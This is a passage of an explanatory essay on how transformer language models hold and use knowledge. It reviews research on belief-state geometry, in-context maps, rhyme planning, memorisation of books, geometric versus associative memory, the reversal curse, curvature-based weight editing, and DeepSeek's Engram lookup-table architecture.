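### A belief that depends on the sequence

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) designed a case where they could calculate beforehand what a network should compute. They generated training text with a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between a few hidden states and outputs a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

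One simple process outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who knows the rule but starts at an unknown point gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now believes with probability 2/3 that a random bit comes next. Continuing in this way gives the following beliefs:

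| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The general rule is

new belief = ηT(x) / sum of the entries of ηT(x)

where η is the row of current probabilities and T(x) is a matrix of the chances of outputting token x while moving from one state to another.

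The chance that the next token is 1 is the same at the start, after "1, 0" and after "0, 1", but the observer's beliefs differ. After "0, 1", the observer can be sure that the token after next is 0, but not in the other two cases. A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this information.

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. A belief about it consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-number residual stream on the tokens alone. They then looked for a matrix W and a vector c that convert the final stream vector a into the correct belief b:

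b ≈ Wa + c

This linear regression has only 195 adjustable numbers, yet it reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs did about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so fitting a regression doesn't by itself produce a fractal.

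In Mess3, the next-token probabilities already reflect the differences between beliefs, and the last layer has to encode those probabilities anyway, so the fractal might be a by-product of good prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which outputs two random bits and then a bit that is 1 only if the two differ. Many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely tracked distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and tracked distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The match with beliefs appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers, and no single layer contained the whole belief.

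These networks evidently carry information about the hidden state that goes beyond the next token, and that information changes with every token they process. The experiment doesn't show how they arrive at it. The Mess3 network handled at most ten tokens at a time, which allows only 59,049 full-length sequences. It trained on at least 64 million, so it could in principle have memorised where many of the possible sequences lead. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether the beliefs are present, not whether the network updates them by the rule. They also note that the possible beliefs about ordinary language would need far more dimensions than the stream has, so a large model could represent them only in compressed form.

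### Maps that come from the prompt

A model cannot have memorised a structure that first appears in its prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by moving repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour, but never mentioned the grid in the prompt. For each word, they averaged its recent stream vectors, then plotted the results along the two directions in which the averages varied most. After a long enough walk, the 16 points at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid. The model also learned to continue the walk, eventually giving about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours.

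In a version with the days of the week, the model represented stored and new structure at the same time. Language models normally represent the days as a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different ring and showed the model pairs of neighbours from it. The calendar ring remained in the two strongest directions in the model's representations, while the new ring appeared in the next two. The model still learned to predict neighbours in the new ring.

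Park and colleagues suggest that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this allows it to predict valid steps. A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation. In an induction circuit, previous-token attention heads copy information about each token to the position after it. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current token earlier in the text and predict it again. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so repeating an earlier continuation always gives a valid step.

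The effects of disabling attention heads support this explanation. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to 30%. Disabling 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 85%. The grid remained after the induction heads were disabled but not after the previous-token heads were, which suggests that it comes from mixing each word with the word before it.

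A small calculation shows why mixing produces a map. Suppose we give every word a random vector of length 1, then add the average of its neighbours' vectors. For words in the middle of the grid, the similarity between direct neighbours rises from about 0 to 0.4, and between diagonal neighbours to 0.1. The similarity between words three or more steps apart stays near 0. Similarity now falls with distance, as it would on a map, although the calculation never uses the map to make a prediction.

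The reply does not explain why the grid becomes visible only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of the text. Park and colleagues had also found, in a preliminary test, that changing the vectors along the plotted directions affects the predictions, so the model may make some use of the grid. If the reply is broadly right, however, the model continues the walk mainly by looking up earlier pairs of words in its context. The apparent formation of knowledge during the run would then be largely retrieval, from the prompt instead of from the weights.

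In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model could use such a map for anything else. The models reliably continued the walk when it was part of their own answer. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new answer before naming the next word, although the map in their activations was just as clear. In a harder task, a few examples defined a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and the models had to apply it to a new word. The best results, on the four-by-four grid, were around 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the only difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the maps largely "inert" because researchers can read them from the stream but the models make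 little use of them.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A rhyming couplet is a better test of whether a model uses what it computes early. The clearest example is in the Anthropic research that *Memory Isn't Real* cites. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

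When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model ended the line with "habit" and wrote a different lead-up to it. They also added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with that word 70% of the time, usually after words that made sense of it. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their tools missed some features.

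Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a testable one, in which a representation of a future word counts as a plan if it causes the model both to write that word later and to prepare for it. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" two words later. But it probably plays no part in producing "is", which would follow whatever the capital was, so it wouldn't count as a plan.

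Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters prepare for words they have not yet written. In the simplest test, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". The largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the coming noun made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying those features by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. When writing couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it early, but they did little to build the line around it.

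In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined which position a model takes the rhyme from. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, a simple linear classifier could predict the coming rhyme word from the residual stream at the line break. To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui replaced the vector there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma 3 27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, where replacing the vector at the last word of the first line worked well. Those two models apparently take the rhyme directly from that word when generating the rhyme, and don't use the copy at the line break.

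The handover in Gemma happens around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of it to five attention heads that copy information from the end of the first line to the line break. Replacing only the information these heads copied from the rhyming word switched the rhyme in 57% of samples, nearly as often as replacing the whole vector.

Other models may plan in more limited ways. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that adding suitable vectors changed both the planned word and the words leading up to it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This shows that models can act on a plan that researchers insert, which is weaker evidence of planning than finding a plan the models formed themselves. Ma and Rui also found that in ordinary text, linear classifiers predicted the token eight places ahead no better than overall word frequencies did. Planning a rhyme is therefore not evidence that models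 usually plan the rest of a sentence in advance.

The couplet involves both stored and generated knowledge. The model learned in training that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", but it generates the plan to end this particular line with "rabbit" as it runs. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. Suppose the software deletes the cache after "His hunger" and rebuilds it with the same model. The plan for "rabbit" returns. If a different model takes over at that point, it may end the line with "habit" instead. Neither the words written so far nor the weights alone contain the plan.

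### Reciting a text one word at a time

*Memory Isn't Real* notes that a model recites the Pledge of Allegiance one word at a time, and concludes that the model's weights contain no complete text. But someone reading the Pledge aloud from a sheet of paper also says one word at a time. The probabilities the model assigns to the words are much better evidence.

Suppose a model reproduces a particular 50-token passage with a probability above 0.5. The probability of the passage is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so their geometric mean must be above

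0.5^(1/50) = 0.986

Ordinary prediction falls far short of this. Qwen2.5 1.5B, one of the models Qasim and colleagues tested, has a perplexity of 17 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, so its average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. Its mean token probability is therefore 1/17, or 0.059. The table shows what different mean probabilities imply for a whole passage. The last column gives the number of bits that someone with the model would need to specify the passage.

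| Mean probability per token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | About 10⁻⁶² | 204 |
| 0.5 | About 10⁻¹⁵ | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 7.6 |
| 0.986 | 0.5 | 1 |

Even a model that gives each correct word a 90% chance would complete the passage only about once in 200 attempts. To recite it reliably, a model needs information about this particular passage as well as about which words usually follow others in English.

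The opening words of a text tell the model which text to continue, but they don't contain the rest of it. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 convey at most 170 bits. A book of 100,000 tokens would take about 200,000 bits to encode, even with a model that predicted the text well enough to need only 2 bits per token. If a model reproduces the book from those ten tokens, nearly all of the remaining information has to come from the weights.

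Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran more than 3,000 experiments to measure how much of 200 books 14 open-weight models had memorised. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of that book, and choosing tokens without randomness, it reproduced nearly the whole text word for word.

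General fluency can't explain that, because a novel isn't predictable enough for a model to complete without having seen it. Some passages are, such as a list of consecutive numbers, and Morris and colleagues found that much apparent recitation of web text was generalisation of this sort. When a model has memorised a book, its parameters encode the book even if they only make each next word likely, since anyone with the model and the opening words can recover the text. The essay's description of details that fade and leave only a changed tendency may be about right for most books, which the models could not reproduce.

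Recitation is weaker evidence of the form in which the weights hold a text. In the Pledge, the words "to the" occur twice and don't determine the next word by themselves, but one more word of context is enough, because "Flag" follows "allegiance to the" and "Republic" follows "and to the". The weights could therefore hold the Pledge as a chain of short, overlapping associations, or as some larger unit that the first words retrieve as a whole. Either would produce the same recitation, so a correct one shows that both continuations are in the weights, but not whether an engineer could change "Republic" without affecting "Flag".

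## Memorised associations and answers the model works out

A model could recite the Pledge of Allegiance from a stored list of pairs, each linking a few words to the word that follows. To give an answer that was never in the training data, it would have to combine several entries from the list as it runs. Alternatively, training might arrange facts in a structure from which unseen answers follow.

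### Two ways to store the same path

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) defines both possibilities for a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. A node could stand for a person or a city, and an edge for a fact that links two nodes. Let Φ(u) be the embedding of node u, and let score(u,v) be how strongly the model predicts v after u.

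In an associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary, nearly uncorrelated vectors, and a weight matrix holds the edges:

score(u,v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = sum over edges (a,b) of Φ(a) Φ(b)ᵀ

This is essentially the rule that linked the sight of a rose to its smell. The score is high only if an edge joins the two nodes.

A geometric memory, in its simplest form, has no such matrix. The embeddings themselves represent the graph:

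score(u,v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The score now reflects how close two nodes are in the whole graph, even if they never appeared together in training.

The associative version of a four-node path, A–B–C–D, gives each node its own dimension. The geometric version places the nodes on a quarter circle, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees.

| Node | Associative embedding | Its scores for A, B, C, D | Geometric embedding | Its scores for A, B, C, D |
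|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,0,0,0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0.87, 0.5, 0 |
| B | (0,1,0,0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.5 |
| C | (0,0,1,0) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87 |
| D | (0,0,0,1) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.87, 1 |

Both versions give a node's neighbours the highest scores, ignoring the geometric version's score for a node with itself, which trained networks usually learn to suppress. They differ on pairs that were not in the training data. Starting from A, C and D both score 0 in the associative memory, but C scores 0.5 and D scores 0 in the geometric memory. The geometric memory's weights therefore already contain the information that C is nearer to A than D is, although no training example did.

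The two versions also differ in whether an engineer can remove one link without affecting the others. In the associative version, she can subtract the link between B and C from W, as with the rose and the steak. In the geometric version, she would have to move some of the points, which would change other scores.

### Finding a path that was not in the training data

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested transformers on a "path-star" graph, in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. The models memorised every edge, in both directions, as a sequence of two tokens. The researchers also trained them on 75% of the paths to produce the route from the root when given the node at the far end, and tested them on the remaining paths.

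Choosing the first node after the root is the hard part, because every later node on the route has only one onward neighbour. With an associative memory, the model would have to work backwards from the far end to the root, looking up one node at a time, before writing the first node.

Such a chain should be very hard to learn. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the model's error, but a chain with one wrong link gives an answer just as wrong as a chain with ten. Until the whole chain is right, the error barely indicates which changes would help, so training time should grow exponentially with the chain's length. Existing proofs don't cover this particular task, so this remains an expectation.

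When the graph was in the prompt, transformers did no better than chance, even with only two paths. When the graph was stored in the weights, they chose the first node correctly for up to 100% of the unseen paths, on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. A random guess among 10,000 paths would be right 0.01% of the time.

This is possible because, after training, the embedding of the node at the far end of a path lay closer to that of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths. The model can therefore pick the root's neighbour nearest to the far end in one comparison, instead of following the long chain. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, the network failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

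The clustering also appeared, more faintly, in transformers trained only on edges. The model thus learns most of the relation between the two ends of a path during training, which leaves a short computation for the forward pass. This fits neither account neatly, because the model neither stored the answer as an item nor worked it out from scratch when asked.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't explain why training produces a geometry. The path-finding examples aren't the cause, since training on the edges alone is enough to produce one. A lack of space isn't the cause either, since the networks were large enough to store every edge as a pair. An associative memory is also easier to learn. On a tiny graph, it took two training steps, while a geometry took about a hundred. The geometry isn't a more compact description either. A path-star graph has about as many edges as nodes, so listing the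 edges takes roughly as much information as recording the nodes' positions.

They have a partial explanation for networks that consist only of embeddings. Training such a network gradually filters out the fine detail of the graph and keeps the broad directions that reflect its overall shape. But these networks have no matrix like W, so studying them can't explain why a deeper network would learn one kind of memory rather than the other.

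The preference also depends on the training setup. In one small network, large random starting embeddings and a low learning rate (the size of each training step) produced a purely associative memory. Raising the learning rate or penalising large weights made the memory more geometric. Two models could therefore learn the same facts and store them in different forms. All of these graphs are artificial, though, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't know how to separate the two kinds of memory inside a deep network.

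### Answers packed into the name

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, use "geometric" for a rather different design. They consider N subjects and R relations, with a random answer for every combination. In their construction, each subject's embedding consists of R blocks, each encoding one answer. Michael Jordan's embedding, for example, would have one block for basketball and another for Brooklyn, where he was born. Given the words "plays the sport of", the feed-forward layer would pass on the first block and suppress the rest, without itself containing any facts about him.

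A block needs about 6 log N numbers to keep the codes for N answers distinguishable, so the embedding has length

d = 6R log N + 1

The feed-forward layer also grows only with the logarithm of N, so doubling the number of subjects barely enlarges it. But every subject needs its own row in the embedding table, which contains N × d numbers, or about 6NR log N. The total number of parameters is similar to that of an associative memory, because the construction moves the facts into the embeddings without compressing them.

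To test whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. With 16 relations, networks with trainable embeddings memorised everything with 128 dimensions, while those with frozen random embeddings needed 512.

In the most telling test, the researchers froze a trained feed-forward layer and replaced all the facts. They drew a new set of random answers and calculated subject embeddings that would encode them in the same format. Without further training, the network answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, which it could not have done if the layer had stored the old pairs.

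The model's errors are also consistent with the design. When the embeddings were too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if the model had output Jordan's birthplace instead of his sport. If the errors were random, 0.37% would be of this kind.

Facts stored this way are still separable. Changing the code in one block changes one answer, and when Ravfogel and colleagues did this in trained networks, the other answers mostly stayed the same. Unseen answers also can't be inferred from the embeddings, because the facts were random. So structured embeddings don't by themselves imply that facts are entangled or that a model can infer new ones.

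Larger models show signs of a similar format. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the answer's first token from the vector at the last token of a name. For facts from Wikipedia that the models already knew, the maps ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time in three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%. The maps worked best about three quarters of the way through the network, which fits the gradual enrichment that Geva and colleagues found. But this evidence is correlational and doesn't show that feed-forward layers in these models merely select from what the vector already contains.

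### Facts that work in only one direction

In the four-node example, the geometric score is the same in both directions because A · B equals B · A. If language models stored ordinary facts this way, a model that learned a fact in one direction could also use it in the other, but often it can't. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

The researchers' main test used invented celebrities, so that the facts could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that the training sentences for one group always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked to complete the sentence with a name, the trained model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. The technology news site The Decoder quotes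 Owain Evans, one of the researchers, as saying that models with 175 billion parameters did no better than models with 350 million.

In a second test, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. Refusals may explain part of this gap. When a writer for The Decoder asked for the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, GPT-4 declined on privacy grounds. The test with invented celebrities is better evidence because the researchers could measure the probability of the right name directly.

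Not every sentence has a valid reverse. "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" doesn't imply that the right answer to "Name a basketball player" is Michael Jordan. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the reversal curse in terms of a relation and its proper inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of".

The failure doesn't show that the weights lack the information. Recall the connections between the sight and smell of the rose, w(i,j) = b(i) × a(j) / 4. Multiplying the smell by the same matrix in the opposite direction gives

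sum over i of b(i) × w(i,j) = a(j)

which is the sight of the rose. The sixteen connections therefore contain the association in both directions, but the network only ever uses them from sight to smell. A transformer's forward pass likewise runs in one direction. In the terms used earlier, the fact may be addressable from the name but not from the description.

More training data doesn't necessarily help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that a few facts appear very often in text while most are rare, so even trillions of tokens may show many facts in only one order. They trained models on every text backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

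Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what such remedies change inside a model. They trained models on many facts in both directions, to show that the relations were reversible, and on some facts in one direction only. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the missing directions was near 0%. They then tried training methods that make the model fill in hidden parts of a sentence. On the invented celebrities, accuracy rose to 86.4% for BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions, and to 45% for Gemma 3 4B. It fell back to 0% if training never required the model to predict the name from the description.

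The models seem to have learned the reverse as a separate fact. In the feed-forward layers, the activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier could not tell from the difference in activations whether two facts were reversals of each other or unrelated. In BERT, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same person. The test covers only linear links, so a more complicated one might still exist.

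*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same solution works by construction. The paper's feed-forward layer can return whichever part of a fact is missing (the subject, the relation or the answer), but it needs a separate key-value pair for each part.

These results suggest that transformers store isolated facts as a list of one-way pairs. Geometry may also depend on the direction in which associations are memorised, since transformers failed on large path-star graphs when they had memorised the edges in only one direction. On tiny graphs, though, one direction was enough to produce a geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open how this relates to the reversal curse.

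### Two facts in one forward pass

Another way to test for structure is to ask a question that needs two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" The model has to find the wife before it can find her mother. Researchers call it two-hop recall when the model has to answer immediately, without first writing the wife's name.

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much capacity this takes. The model could store the answers to all possible chains in each subject's embedding. But with ten relations, a subject has ten one-step answers and 1,000 three-step answers, so the embedding soon becomes impractically long. The model could instead look up one fact per layer, but then every layer involved needs a table of all the facts. If the model can write down the wife's name, a single layer is enough, because the name goes back in as a new token and its embedding supplies the next answer.

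A real model has a similar problem with depth. Hochman and colleagues found that the layers most important for a name are mainly in the first quarter of the network. If the wife's name appears only in a later layer, the earlier layers that would normally add facts about her have already run. Biran and colleagues named their 2024 paper, *Hopping Too Late*, after this problem.

Ravfogel and colleagues write that language models struggle with multi-hop questions, summarising that paper, another from 2024 by Yang and colleagues, and later work. Even a right answer doesn't prove that the model chained two facts, because it may have learned a direct link from the question to the answer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that models have succeeded on artificial facts only with exponentially more data, examples that gradually become harder, or very long training.

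Still, large models can sometimes combine two facts to answer a question, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when asked about the web-spinning animal's legs. So the weights can produce some two-step answers, but knowing both facts does not guarantee the answer, whereas it would in a geometry that covered everything the model knows.

### Separating recitation from reasoning by curvature

The tests so far measure whether a model can use a fact in a new way. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, instead divided the weights into parts and removed some of them. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises as the weights move in a particular direction.

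For a single memorised passage, the error rises very sharply in some directions, because a small change in them spoils the recitation. But these directions differ from one passage to the next. Suppose one direction has a curvature, a measure of how sharply the error rises, of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, so its average is 1. Another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised text and 0 for the other 999, so its average is only 0.1. Averaged over many texts, the directions that serve memorised passages therefore have low curvature, while those that many texts share have higher curvature.

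To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. For each weight matrix W, they worked out the main patterns v in the incoming activations and the main patterns u in the gradients, which measure how the error responds to changes in the matrix's output. They could then write the matrix as a sum:

W = sum over i and j of C(i,j) u_i v_jᵀ, where C(i,j) = u_iᵀ W v_j

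Multiplying the strengths of u_i and v_j gives the approximate curvature of each term. The researchers kept the highest-curvature terms that made up 60% of the total and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
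| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. But this general damage can't explain why recitation nearly disappeared while logical reasoning survived, and in some tests improved.

Fact recall and logic probably fell by different amounts because the weights they use are shared across texts to different degrees. A rule for combining "and" and "not" applies to any expression containing those words, so many texts depend on the same directions, whereas very few need the name of a particular company's chief executive. If a question comes with a passage containing the answer, the model can use its general ability to find and copy information, which explains why supplying the source protected the score.

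The results for individual relations support this explanation. Accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original score, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. Merullo and colleagues used figures from an earlier OLMo model to order the relations roughly by how often the training text mentions the two parts of a fact together. Accuracy generally fell most on the rare ones. Chief executives were also the relation for which Hernandez and colleagues could find no linear formula in GPT-J.

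Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It may have lost either a memorised sum or a precise mechanism for addition that few texts need. Low average curvature shows only that a direction is rarely important, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about which explanation is right.

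The split between memorisation and reasoning is one of degree. Before any editing, both memorised passages and ordinary text used both sets of directions. At one late layer, memorised passages activated the lower half of the directions about 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth about 26% more strongly. The researchers chose the 60% cut-off, and it does not mark a natural break in the weights. Any cut-off of this kind would divide factual recall, with a country's largest city mostly on one side and a company's chief executive mostly on the other.

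## Models that add a separate lookup table

Merullo and colleagues had to search a trained model for the weights that factual recall depends on, but engineers can also give a model a separate place to store factual associations before training starts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a January 2026 paper by Cheng, Tian and colleagues from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes one such design, called Engram. The researchers argue that ordinary transformers have no built-in lookup operation, so they have to "simulate retrieval through computation". One of their examples is the readout in which a model took six layers to get from Wales to Diana, Princess of Wales. In their view, this takes a lot of computation to rebuild a table entry and uses up layers that the model could use for reasoning.

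### From the last few words to a table row

Engram adds a module to a few layers of a transformer, such as layers 2 and 15 of 30 in the main experiment. At every position, the module works in four steps:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens. It treats tokens as the same if they differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space.
2. Fixed formulas called hash functions turn each short sequence into row numbers. Each length has eight hash functions, each with its own table, so the module reads sixteen rows.
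3. It joins the rows into one vector e and multiplies e by two learned matrices to get a key k and a value v.
4. It compares the key with the current residual stream x to set a gate between 0 and 1, multiplies the value by the gate, and adds the result to the stream.

The last step is

gate = σ(norm(x) · norm(k) / √d)

x(new) = x + gate × v

Here norm rescales a vector, d is the number of entries in x (2,560 in the main experiment), and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Ignoring some learned scale factors, the input to σ is about 50.6 times the cosine of the angle between the stream and the key. A key unrelated to the stream has a cosine near 0, which gives a gate of about 0.5. A cosine of 0.05 gives 0.93, and one of −0.05 gives 0.07, so a slight match or mismatch with the context is enough to open or close the gate.

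*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) writes the operation as h′ = h + R(h, e(x)), where x now stands for the input tokens and h for the stream. The tokens alone determine which rows the module reads, and the stream affects only how the model uses them. The software can therefore compute the row numbers before the first layer runs and fetch the rows in advance. When Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table in the computer's main memory instead of on the AI chips, the model ran at most 2.8% slower.

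Different sequences have to share rows because there are far more possible sequences than rows. DeepSeek later built Engram into a much larger model, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes as having 552 billion parameters plus 196 billion in the tables. After similar tokens are merged, its vocabulary has about 99,000 entries, which can form 9.8 billion pairs, but each table has only about 16 million rows, or one for every 600 pairs. Two pairs that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the other seven, so the combination of rows still distinguishes them.

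This is lookup in a more literal sense than the key-value interpretation of a feed-forward layer, where every pair can contribute. But the lookup is very local. At "Jordan" in the Jordan prompt, the module reads the rows for "Michael Jordan". At "of", where the model has to produce the answer, the module reads the rows for "sport of" and "the sport of", which are the same for every athlete, so attention heads still have to bring information about Jordan to that position.

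### Fewer experts and a table

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which most feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for Engram's table of 5.7 billion parameters, the researchers cut the number of routed experts per layer from 72 to 55. They also trained a model of 39.5 billion parameters with a larger table of 18.5 billion.

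| Test | Experts only | Engram, same total size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

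The abstract lists a 3.4-point gain on MMLU, but the results table shows 3.0. The 3.4 figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

Surprisingly, PopQA hardly improved. If a table helped mainly by letting the model store more facts, this score should have risen more than the reasoning scores. The experts that the table replaced could probably hold about as many facts as the table. That would fit the experiments with invented biographies, where networks could store facts without any feed-forward layers. The result with the larger table also supports this explanation, since PopQA rose by almost two points when the model had 12.8 billion more parameters to store facts in.

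In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues varied the share of spare capacity (the parameters a model doesn't use for a given token) that went to the table. Prediction error was lowest when the share was 20% to 25%. At about 60%, the model did only as well as one with no table, and above that it did worse. A table can replace some of the computation in the experts, but evidently not most of it.

The Qwen team at Alibaba found less benefit from replacing experts with a table. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in tables. In preliminary tests at a fixed total size, a table with 25% of the parameters reduced the prediction error slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197, but the BBH score fell from 65.7 to 65.5 and the MMLU score from 68.3 to 67.7. Scores improved when the team added a table without removing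 any experts. In one such test, BBH rose from 53.4 to 57.6 and MMLU from 62.8 to 64.7. The five-point gain on BBH in the matched comparison may therefore depend on how DeepSeek trained its models.

### Reaching a later stage in fewer layers

According to Cheng and colleagues, reasoning improves because the table leaves the model more layers for harder work. If the table identifies a name or set phrase at layer 2, the next few layers don't have to.

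To test this, they ran named entities through the Engram model and the experts-only model and compared the vectors at the last token of each name. They used centered kernel alignment, which is high for two layers if names with similar vectors in one layer also have similar vectors in the other, even if the vectors themselves differ between layers. Layer 5 of the Engram model most closely resembled about layer 12 of the experts-only model. The logit lens results were consistent with this, since the Engram model's early layers gave predictions closer to its final ones than the experts-only model's early layers did.

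The seven-layer difference probably overstates the saving for ordinary text, because a table of short sequences should help most at the last token of a name, and much of a text consists of other words. Resemblance between layers also doesn't show that the model uses the remaining layers for reasoning.

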